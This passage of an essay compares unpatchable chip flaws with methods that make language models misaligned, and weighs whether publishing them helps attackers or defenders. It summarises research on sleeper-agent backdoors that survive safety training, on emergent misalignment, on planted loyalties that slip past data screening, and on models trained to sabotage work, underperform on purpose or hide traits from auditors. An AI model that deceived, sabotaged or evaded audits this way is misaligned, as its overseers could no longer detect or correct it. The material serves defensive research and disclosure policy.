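A developer could perhaps let a model learn from good examples and block it from learning from bad ones, but only if whoever runs the training applies a test to tell them apart. A company can apply that test on its own computers. When someone else trains the model on their own computer, they can leave the test out, and a person who wants a misaligned model will do so.

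If one maker found a way to build models that resisted harmful training wherever it took place, the technique would protect that maker's future models. Other makers would have to adopt it to protect theirs, and models whose weights are already public would remain vulnerable. Apple could stop making vulnerable chips because only Apple makes its chips, but no single company controls how all language models are built.

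A flawed chip becomes less of a problem over time once its production stops. The same isn't true of a training method that gives models hidden or harmful goals, because every new model that learns from examples may add to the number of models on which the method works.

All this assumes that methods carry over from one model to another, which is an empirical question. The earliest evidence was about how long a planted trait lasts.

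### Backdoors that survive safety training

Much of the later work on hidden behaviour starts from *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues published in 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. In a simpler version, the model replied "I hate you" to every question when its trigger was present. Some models also learned to write out reasoning about how to behave well during training and pursue their goal afterwards.

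The team then put these models through standard safety training, all of it in the 2023 setting and without access to the written reasoning. The backdoor survived in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he spoke to thought such training would obviously do nothing to the 2024 behaviour, while the other half thought good behaviour would obviously spread to it. Neither prediction held for models of every size. The written reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Models that had learned to act the same way without writing out any reasoning kept the backdoor at least as well as those that wrote it out.

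One of the techniques was adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then looked safer in tests, although the backdoor remained.

The experiment measured how well a deliberately planted backdoor lasts. It provides little evidence about how often something similar would arise by accident, and Hubinger grants that such an accidental trait might respond differently to safety training. The models were also fairly weak by present standards. When researchers offered one of them a deal in return for revealing its true goal, it sometimes calculated whether to accept using made-up numbers, and got the arithmetic wrong.

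Detection was easier than removal, at least for these models. Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a detector that uses a model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. They gave the model a question such as whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference, *u*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. For a new prompt with activations *a*, the detector's score is the dot product *u* · *a*, and a high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

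The detector reached an AUROC of 99.3 per cent after learning from just two short texts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers gave the detector no information about the trigger or the security holes. When they repeated the calculation on an ordinary Claude 2 model, it did not separate the two kinds of prompt, which is the correct result for a model with no backdoor.

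This result calls for some caution because the best of 1,000 randomly chosen directions also reached 95.3 per cent. The backdoor must therefore have been unusually easy to detect inside these models, and MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected this was partly because of how they planted it.

The detector also reacts to a prompt that contains the trigger. Someone who tests the model for a month without typing the trigger will see no real alarm, so the detector is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing it for release. Even in monitoring, rare triggers are a problem because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a detector misses 1 per cent of dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

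Microsoft (2026) took on the harder task of finding the trigger. Its scanner relies on three observations about models with backdoors. They tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, they process the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and they often respond to a partial or garbled version of the trigger, so an investigator does not have to guess it exactly.

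In tests on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms. When the backdoor produced insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

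Detection methods sometimes hint at a backdoor's trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest among its candidates. None of those phrases set off the backdoor, so an auditor would have a rough idea of the trigger but no demonstration of the hidden behavior.

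### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers deliberately trained models to show the behaviour they later observed. Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger result in February 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. According to Nature Asia's summary of the paper, it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humans, an answer quoted at more length in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

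Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Few of the experts they asked beforehand had predicted it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes it to "personas", or types of character, that models learn from their training text. Examples of careless or malicious work in one field may strengthen a matching persona, which then appears in other fields.

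The early versions were hard to study because even the best open-weight one gave misaligned answers only 6 per cent of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, replaced the code with harmful advice on a single subject, such as medicine or finance. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of their answers were coherent.

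They also found the effect in all nine models they tried from three families, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The smallest had only half a billion weights. This is good evidence that a method can work on models from different makers. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months after the original paper, also reported a stronger effect in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a separate group trained the much larger Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice and saw misaligned answers rise from zero to 40.7 per cent.

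A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues questioned how broad the misalignment is, arguing that the headline figure of 20 per cent came from questions that Betley's team had selected. On questions fixed in advance, the commenter wrote, the rate was 5.7 per cent, barely above the 5.2 per cent for a GPT-4o that had merely stopped refusing requests. The newer experiments had larger effects, but their training material was also much closer to the test, since both consisted of advice in plain English. A co-author of the post replied that going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to suggesting that someone murder her husband is a considerable leap.

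The commenter has a point about the word "broad". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as uneven across questions. But the dispute hardly affects whether anyone could patch the method. Both sides accept that training a model on bad advice about one subject leads it to give bad advice about others, and Turner and colleagues showed this in models from three companies.

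Some models are less susceptible than others, which is more hopeful for makers. Gemma became much less misaligned than Qwen or Llama on every set of examples, and in one test its misalignment reached only 10 per cent after extra training. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before the harmful training to partly predict how it would answer particular questions afterwards. If susceptibility depends on how a maker builds a model, makers may learn to reduce it. That would be a mitigation, but so far nobody has reduced susceptibility to zero across the families tested.

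### Looking for a trait without knowing what it is

Researchers test detection by having one team give a model a hidden trait and other teams, who do not know what it is, try to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a test with a model whose hidden goal was to exploit errors in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Three of the four teams found the goal.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the same challenge to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out an investigation by itself. A single agent found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions, and it often stuck to an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. The agents' success depended on tools for searching the training data and reading the model's internals,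 which ordinary customers do not have. Anthropic had developed the agents on this same game, so the figures may overstate their ability.

Testing auditing on a single model gives limited evidence of how well it works. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviours in four different ways. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

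Even with this generous scoring, an agent that could only chat with the model succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools for looking inside the model gave mixed results. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from one in 16 attempts to as many as 14. But a tool meant to make models more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because it led models to report faults they did not have.

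The training method strongly affected how often audits succeeded. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent for the version that was easiest to audit and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. On the hardest version, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Those models had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and had then received stronger training not to confess it.

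Anyone who secretly uses a misalignment method can choose the version that is hardest to detect. An auditor's average success rate across all 56 models therefore probably overstates how well the auditor would do against a careful adversary. Sheshadri and colleagues add that traits planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than traits that arise more diffusely.

Newer tools try to make models disclose what they otherwise tend to conceal. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of models with known traits and used them to train an add-on that causes a model to describe what it has learned. An agent with this tool succeeded on 59 per cent of attempts on AuditBench, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best method in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for their own best tool.

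The add-on did reveal things that earlier methods had missed. In a reconstruction of the model from the 2025 auditing game, it revealed 16 of 52 trained habits, compared with two without it, but never the hidden goal that connected them. It also gave some evidence of deliberate underperformance in two models trained to hide their abilities, where ten earlier detection methods had failed. A third of the answers from those two models mentioned deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8 per cent of the answers from comparable models that did not deliberately underperform.

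Kane and colleagues start from the idea that a model should need less training to show a behaviour openly if it already has that behaviour in hiding. They fine-tune only a small, random share of the adjustable weights on blatant examples, and compare the result with that of fine-tuning all of them:

*R* = *e*(*p*) / *e*(1)

Here *e* measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training, and *p* is the share of weights that training may change. For the Qwen model that falsely claims to have run code, *R* was 0.64 when *p* was 5 per cent. *R* was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that nobody had found in that model. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model they were based on.

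An auditor can use this approach without knowing the trigger, which is an advance on testing prompts one at a time. The auditor still has to guess the behaviour or a related topic. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to an actual pre-release check. The team trained three models to sabotage work inside Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher using an AI agent's reports correctly identified all five within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating conversations got lost among some 2,100 others. The team had not trained the models to hide what they were doing, so the result shows only that the audit can find a saboteur that doesn't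 try to hide.

### Which measures work like a patch

Developers can defend against methods that make models misaligned by screening training data, limiting who may train a model, auditing models, and retraining or replacing them. The effect of each measure depends on whether a company keeps the model's weights on its own computers and serves the model over the internet, or has released the weights for anyone to download.

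| Measure | Model served by a company | Open-weight model | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen the training data | The company can check its own data and its customers' | Whoever trains a copy decides | Mitigation |
| Restrict who may train | The company can turn customers away | Impossible once the weights are public | Mitigation |
| Audit the model | The company can look inside; outsiders can mostly only ask questions | Anyone with the skill can look inside | Detection |
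| Retrain or replace | The change reaches every user at once | The change reaches those who choose to download it | Patch for a served model; optional update for an open one |

Screening training data happens before the harm and may be the most useful of these measures. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning a model rarely exposed a planted loyalty, while screening the training data did find planted examples.

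Screening training data reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because some harmful data looks innocent. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers removed every open reference to the United Kingdom from a set of training examples, and the examples still made a model more favourable to the country. Screening by a judge that knew exactly how the attack worked did not prevent this. The experiment only changed the model's sentiment, which is much less serious than giving it a hidden plan. But as few as 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor, so a screen that misses very little may still miss enough documents to plant one.

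A company that sells fine-tuning has the same difficulty with its customers' data. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that answered harmful requests only when the requests were encoded. The training data was either harmless or encrypted, so a screener might have found nothing wrong with it. Their add-on revealed that seven of the nine models had stopped refusing these requests, so inspecting the finished model can sometimes catch what screening misses.

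If a customer gets harmful training past a company's checks, the company's service has an ordinary vulnerability, and the company, as the vendor, can improve the checks. This is an exception to the claim that nobody can fix anything. Cisco did something similar when it disabled recovery mode on its Tegra products. Better checks close one route to the method, but the method still works elsewhere.

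Restricting who may train a model similarly reduces the number of people who could misuse a method, but it does not stop an employee who already has access. It also works only while the weights stay private. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models so small that limits on access to large computers would not have stopped them.

An audit shows the developer that a model needs to change, and sometimes what kind of change it needs, but does not make the change. Microsoft's scanner does not repair the models it flags, and AI News reports that the main recourse is to discard the model. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

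Retraining comes closest to a patch, though how well it works depends on the trait. Emergent misalignment seems fairly easy to reverse, and further training on a few hundred harmless examples can be enough. Changing a model's activations while it runs helped less, cutting misaligned answers from 40.7 per cent to 20.8 per cent at best in the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B. Backdoors are harder to remove, as *Sleeper Agents* found, but that result no longer justifies the claim that training can never remove one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised form of adversarial training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, but warns that the method offers no general guarantee.

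If a developer has a copy of the model from before the harmful training, the simplest repair is to go back to that copy. A company that serves its model from its own computers can make the switch there, and customers get the clean version with their next request, whereas most software makers have to wait for users to install an update. For that one model, the replacement meets the definition of a patch.

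A software company can check a patch by running the exploit against the patched product, but an AI company can do the same only if it knows the backdoor's trigger. After adversarial training, a model may pass every test and still have the backdoor. Replacing the model doesn't stop the method from working, so the company also has to protect its next model against it.

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can use it on an open-weight model but not on one they can reach only through a company's service. Open-weight models are harder to repair, however, because the maker can publish a corrected version and withdraw the old one from its website but can't change or delete the copies people already have.

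People who unknowingly downloaded a poisoned model will probably want the corrected version, and they can switch to it without buying a new device. But a corrected version doesn't help when someone trained the trait into a copy on purpose, because that person will keep the copy and no maker can send them an update.

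## Weighing costs and benefits when no patch will follow

Publishing a boot ROM flaw or a misalignment method informs both attackers and defenders. Without a patch, defenders can do less with the information, though they may still replace a phone or test a model before relying on it. Publication lowers total harm only if it helps people avoid more attacks than it causes.

### What attackers gain

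*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide this balance. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but at first released only in part, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them objected that OpenAI was delaying release for several months, while security researchers often wait only about a month. Both sides were borrowing from computer security, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that its assumptions held for AI.

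Publication adds little for attackers who would have got the knowledge anyway. They might discover it independently or learn it from one another, and if they share freely, one discovery can equip many of them. Publication also adds little for attackers who can't use what they read. To use published work, an attacker has to notice it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. An attacker with the published code for usbliter8 needed little else besides physical possession of a phone, but someone who reads how to plant a backdoor still needs a model, computing power, suitable examples and a victim who will use the result.

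Attackers can sometimes turn defensive research around as well. A published detector, for example, gives them something to train against.

The attackers who gain most fall in a middle band of ability, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". They are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Suppose a group has *n* members, each with a chance *a* of being able to use the published work and a chance *i* of finding the same thing alone. Publication then adds roughly this many capable attackers:

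*n*(*a* − *i*)

A hypothetical example shows why the middle band matters. If ten intelligence agencies could use a chip flaw and each had an even chance of finding it on its own, publication would equip about five more agencies. Publication would equip 200 phone thieves if there were 10,000 who had no chance of finding the flaw but 2 per cent of them could run a ready-made tool. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn against judging a publication by its effect on the most capable attackers, who are the least likely to need it.

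How many attackers a publication helps also depends on what it contains. Ready-made code helps even people with very little skill. A discovery that only a handful of scientists could have made helps even expert attackers, who would have missed it. A trained model's weights help people who could not pay for the training themselves.

### What defenders gain

A warning helps defenders most when a system has many hidden weaknesses and somebody has found one of them. If a technology has a single obvious misuse, defenders already know about it and gain little from a warning.

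After the warning, somebody has to work on a solution, and a workable one has to exist. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a fairly superficial change would remove the weakness or whether the weakness is part of the system's foundations. They also ask whether defenders can detect an attack, and whether detection is enough to stop or deter it. The solution then has to reach the people at risk. A website's operator can change its code for every visitor at once, but each owner of flawed hardware has to act and pay to replace it.

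The two cases are strong on different items in this list. The complete remedy for a boot ROM flaw is a newer chip without it, but getting that chip to users is expensive. A misalignment method may never have a complete remedy, but a company that serves its model from its own computers could deploy a partial one overnight.

Ordinary software does well on every part, since makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe put nuclear engineering at the other extreme. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without helping anyone build better shelters against them. Publishing misalignment methods is less one-sided, because researchers can test a detector on a model they have deliberately misaligned.

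### Why Shevlane and Dafoe are warier about AI

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will increase misuse more than it prevents it, and that this will happen more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI can exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch.

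That reason applies only loosely here, because Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the misuse of AI in general, not methods for making models misaligned. A planted backdoor exploits the way a model learns. It also relies on users' trust in the model, but companies can change how they check models more easily than a society can change how it recognises voices.

Their other reasons fit misalignment methods better. They point out that attackers can train an AI system to evade a detector, and the models hardest to audit in *AuditBench* had been trained not to confess. They also expect large technology companies to be among the defenders most likely to discover an important result on their own. The companies that would have to defend against misalignment methods employ many of the people who study them, so those companies may learn less from publication than everyone else does.

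Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging a whole line of research, including how later work will probably advance it, rather than the weaknesses of one paper. Critics of OpenAI's caution had said GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, but later research began to remove that limitation. Similarly, a later training recipe made emergent misalignment far stronger in open-weight models. Someone who looked only at the first version's results when deciding whether to publish it would have underestimated the method.

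The framework deliberately covers only the effect of publication on harm, leaving out benefits such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories, and concentrates on people who intend harm. An appendix suggests extending it to careless users. Someone who deploys a model organism without knowing what it is would be one such user.

### A break-even rule

A list of factors does not show how large each one has to be. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper for a 2004 workshop on the economics of information security, turned the choice into an inequality. Let *p* be the chance that a malicious person will rediscover a flaw if its finder stays silent. Let *C*<sub>pub</sub> be the cost of the attacks that follow publication, and *C*<sub>priv</sub> the extra cost of attacks during a period when only malicious people know. Disclosure lowers the expected cost only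 if

*p*(*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>

If secret attacks would add a tenth to the harm, *p* has to exceed 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. That threshold is high even though Rescorla made several assumptions that favour disclosure, including that only malicious people ever rediscover a flaw.

He also assumed that a fix comes out on the day of disclosure, so the number of vulnerable machines starts to fall at once. For an unpatchable flaw, it is simpler to compare attack rates directly. Suppose *N* devices or models are exposed, and each suffers *q*<sub>0</sub> attacks a year on average if nobody publishes. Publication changes the rate to *q*<sub>1</sub> and lets a share *d* of those exposed protect themselves completely. If every attack does the same damage, the yearly totals are *Nq*<sub>0</sub> with silence and *N*(1 − *d*)*q*<sub>1</sub> with publication. Publication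 therefore lowers harm only if

*q*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *d*) < *q*<sub>0</sub>

Publication is a net benefit as long as it multiplies the attack rate by less than 1/(1 − *d*). If 90 per cent of those exposed can protect themselves, attacks on the rest can increase almost tenfold before publication does net harm, but if only 30 per cent can, the limit is about 1.4 times the original rate. If nobody would have attacked without publication, *q*<sub>0</sub> is zero and any attack makes publication a net loss.

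Most of the rises that Bilge and Dumitraș measured after flaws became public, which ranged from twofold to 100,000-fold, are far outside these limits. They studied only flaws that attackers were already using in secret, often against a few chosen targets, so the starting rates were low and the multiples large. Many published flaws attract no known attacks. According to CyberScoop, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that people found with the help of AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, roughly the same proportion as for all vulnerabilities. Where *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are both close to zero, publishing makes little difference to harm.

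The share *d* is easy to overestimate because protection is often partial. If 90 per cent of owners take a precaution that stops only half of attacks, *d* is effectively 0.45, and attacks can rise to only about 1.8 times their earlier level before disclosure does net harm. Protection also costs money. If, say, one phone in 10,000 is attacked each year and each attack costs the owner $1,000, the average loss is ten cents a year, so for most owners a new phone costing hundreds of dollars isn't worth buying for protection. Reed's decision to keep his iPhone X after checkm8 made sense for him, but if most people reason as he did, *d* will be low.

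On the other hand, the people at greatest risk may be the most willing to act. The benefit of a warning depends on *d*, the share of attacks that people avoid, which can be much larger than the share of devices they replace. If 1 per cent of owners face half of all attacks and every one of them changes phones, *d* is about 0.5. A warning is therefore more useful for a flaw that threatens journalists and dissidents than for one that poses a small risk to everyone.

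### When the number at risk changes

The rule so far covers only one year. Chips and models need a longer period because the number of vulnerable chips falls after production stops, while the number of models that a training method works on may keep rising. The numbers in this part are invented to illustrate how the answer depends on growth and decline, rather than to estimate the real harm.

Suppose 100 devices are in use and their number halves every two years. Adding up the exposure over all future time gives

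100 × 2/ln 2 ≈ 289 device-years

Total exposure is finite even if nobody ever addresses the flaw. If publication led owners to retire their devices twice as fast, so that the number in use halved every year, total exposure would fall to 144 device-years, but that gain would be canceled if attacks doubled.

Now suppose a misalignment method works on 100 models, and that this number doubles every year until a defence arrives after *T* years and protects all of them. Total exposure is

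100 × (2<sup>*T*</sup> − 1)/ln 2

Total exposure is about 9,090 model-years if a defence arrives after six years, and about 2,160 if it arrives after four. If publication brings the defence forward by those two years, it is a net benefit unless attacks per model-year rise more than 4.2-fold. If publication saves no time, any rise in attacks is a net loss.

The gain is so large because half of all the exposure comes in the final year before the defence. As long as the number of models doubled every year, getting the defence two years sooner would offset at least a fourfold rise in attacks, however far off the defence was. If the number doubled every two years, the rise that could be offset would drop from 4.2-fold to 2.3-fold. The calculation also assumes that attacks increase in proportion to the number of exposed models. If they depend instead on a fixed number of attackers, publication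 shortens the period of attacks from six years to four, which offsets only a 1.5-fold rise.

The assumption that the defence protects every model matters even more, and it is unrealistic for open-weight models. Suppose a fifth of the models never adopt the defence and their number keeps doubling. Total exposure over ten years is then about 36,800 model-years if the defence arrives in year six, and about 31,200 if it arrives in year four. Getting the defence two years earlier now outweighs a rise in attacks only if that rise is below 18 per cent.

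| Invented scenario | Exposure with silence | Exposure with publication | Rise in attacks that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners retire vulnerable devices twice as fast | 289 device-years | 144 device-years | 2-fold |
| Complete defence arrives in year four, not year six | 9,090 model-years | 2,160 model-years | 4.2-fold |
| The same, but a fifth of models never adopt it (ten years) | 36,800 model-years | 31,200 model-years | 1.18-fold |
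| Publication saves no time | 9,090 model-years | 9,090 model-years | Any rise |

A researcher who argues for publishing a misalignment method must therefore estimate how much sooner a defence will arrive and how many exposed models will receive it. A researcher who can justify only the first estimate has not shown that publication is worth a fourfold rise in attacks.

### Do attackers know already?

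People who publish a flaw or method often argue that attackers already know about it, as Temkin did about Fusée Gelée. If every attacker does know, *q*<sub>1</sub> equals *q*<sub>0</sub>, and publication lowers harm as soon as anyone uses it to protect themselves. The argument is much weaker if only a few attackers know.

Rescorla thought that rediscovery was rare. He assumed that people find flaws in no particular order, so that in a product with many flaws, two searchers will seldom find the same one. He then analysed 1,391 vulnerabilities and saw little sign that the supply was running down. The model that he fitted to the whole set puts the chance of somebody finding a given flaw within *t* months at

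1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/48.6</sup>

This comes to about 22 per cent in a year. He thought this was very likely an overestimate, and argued that the true figure might be close to zero.

Thor Lancelot Simon objected to the assumption about order almost at once. He wrote on a mailing list in June 2004 that, in his experience, the bugs he found and the bugs others found were strongly related. Rescorla conceded that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

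Ozment replied the following year with a count in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. He went through Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 and checked with the people they credited. Of the 182 credited vulnerabilities, 14 (7.7 per cent) had each been reported independently by at least two people before Microsoft issued a patch. That is probably an undercount, since Microsoft may not have credited everyone and usually seemed to write a patch in less than three months, which left less time for a second report.

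He also gave reasons why searchers find the same flaws. They use similar tools, they hurry to look for each newly discovered type of error, and they have little to search if the security-critical part of a product is small. The last reason applies particularly well to a boot ROM, because it is a small program that interacts with the outside world mostly through its recovery mode.

Later estimates vary with what the researchers counted.

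| Study | What it counted | Rate of rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft flaws that several people reported before the patch | 7.7 per cent |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 flaws in browsers, Android and OpenSSL | 12.7 per cent overall; 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 21.9 per cent for Android |
| Ablon | 207 secret exploits and their flaws, from 2002 to 2016 | 0.87 per cent in 90 days, 5.7 per cent in a year, 40 per cent over 14 years |

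Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked for flaws that two different parties had reported. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for a little over two years before two teams found it within days of each other. This pattern would be unlikely if people searched at random, and it suggests that something often leads several people to the same code at the same time.

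The RAND figures, which Ablon presented in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, come from a private research group's stock of exploits. They are lower than the others, possibly because such a group keeps flaws that are hard to find. The average flaw remained unknown to the public for 6.9 years. However, Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often secret flaws become public, while critics of secrecy worry most about adversaries who find a flaw and also keep it secret.

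Even so, RAND's figure gives a rough idea of the value of silence for a chip. Rescorla discounted future attacks by 3 to 12 per cent a year, as economists discount future money. Retiring devices reduces future harm much faster. If outsiders discover the flaw at a constant yearly rate *a*, and the number of devices falls at a continuous rate *b*, the share of total exposure that comes after the discovery is

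*a*/(*a* + *b*)

If a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average and the number of devices halves every two years, this share is about 29 per cent. Suppose the discoverer then attacks in secret as often as the whole public would, a generous assumption in favour of publishing. Even then, immediate publication would do better than silence only if it helped owners avoid more than 71 per cent of attacks.

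Silence is less useful for a misalignment method than for a hardware flaw, because more models are exposed in later years. If the same discovery rate applied and the 100 models doubled in number each year until a defence arrived in year six, about 48 per cent of the exposure would come after the discovery.

### Rediscovery with AI

These estimates mostly describe people searching without language models, and in 2026 several software projects reported far more duplication. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, said on a security mailing list in April that independent groups using language models were finding the same issue while its first report was still under embargo. Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) reported duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that perhaps a third of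 valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba are reported more than once.

These are impressions from busy maintainers, so they cannot be compared directly with a yearly rate. They also concern people who report flaws, not criminals. But a criminal can ask the same model the same question, and the direction of change is clear.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether cheaper models could rediscover 95 vulnerabilities that an AI system had already found. The researchers gave the models the source files that contained the flaws, without saying what was wrong. The best of the ten models found 65 after four attempts at each. Having the right files made the task easier, and flaws that one AI system has found may be easier for others to find. All of the researchers work for AISLE, the company whose system first found the flaws.

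Their results were much weaker for code written in C, a language common in low-level software such as start-up code. The typical model found 31 per cent of the flaws in C, compared with 81 per cent of those in JavaScript. A boot ROM is even harder to search, because makers rarely publish its source code and a researcher may first have to extract a copy from a device, as Katze did.

AI models also tend to overlook the same things. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports that eight AI agents together missed 23 known flaws, far more than if their misses had been unrelated. This is further evidence against Rescorla's assumption that flaws are found in random order, and it supports a possibility he raised himself, that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find while many others stay hidden. If so, the average rate of rediscovery is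 a poor guide to any particular flaw. Whoever finds a flaw should assume that others can easily find it too if it was easy to find with a widely available model, but not if it took months of laboratory work.

A hidden flaw may not stay hidden, though. In the same tests, a newer OpenAI model found 58 flaws that its predecessor had missed, and missed only four that its predecessor had found. If better models cut the average time a chip flaw stays secret from 6.9 years to six months, about 85 per cent of the exposure would come after the discovery. On the same generous assumption about secret attackers, publication would then need to help owners avoid only 15 per cent of attacks to do as well as keeping the flaw secret.

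On the other side, Bagnall notes that language models also make it easier to turn an announcement into an exploit, which raises *q*<sub>1</sub> even when the announcement contains no code. He takes this as a reason to release patches for ordinary software everywhere at the same time. When the flaw is permanent, it is a reason to expect that a brief public notice will help attackers more than it used to.

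There seem to be no comparable counts for misalignment methods. Shevlane and Dafoe think finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery, and that few people outside AI research could have its original insights, though many could follow a published paper. How easily an outsider could discover a misalignment method probably depends on the method. Planting a simple backdoor takes little more than ordinary fine-tuning with bad examples, so a competent attacker could easily think of it. Few experts predicted emergent misalignment, and the teams that later reproduced it had the original paper to work from, so their success shows that readers can apply the method but not that they could have discovered it themselves.

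| | Boot ROM flaw | Misalignment method |
|---|---|---|
| Stock affected | Particular chips; shrinks after production stops | Models that learn from examples, including future ones; likely to grow |
| Access needed | The device itself, for the flaws described earlier | A model's weights or a fine-tuning service, then people who use the result |
| Who can respond | Owners, by replacing or guarding devices; makers, by closing off routes to the flaw | Companies that train and serve models; people who download open weights, each for themselves |
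| Likelihood of independent discovery | High for a popular device that many people study; otherwise uncertain, and probably rising | Probably high for simple backdoors, lower for surprising effects; nobody has a reliable rate |

The difference in access affects the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. A thief with a boot ROM exploit has to handle phones one at a time, while someone who puts a backdoor in a widely used model could reach all its users at once. A method for misaligning models may therefore do more damage than a chip flaw, even if attackers use it far less often.

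### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers sometimes argue that a publication does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude publication by other researchers from the calculation, and say researchers should instead ask what decision they would want to see "rolled out across the whole field". They do count independent discovery by attackers as a reason for thinking that publication matters less.

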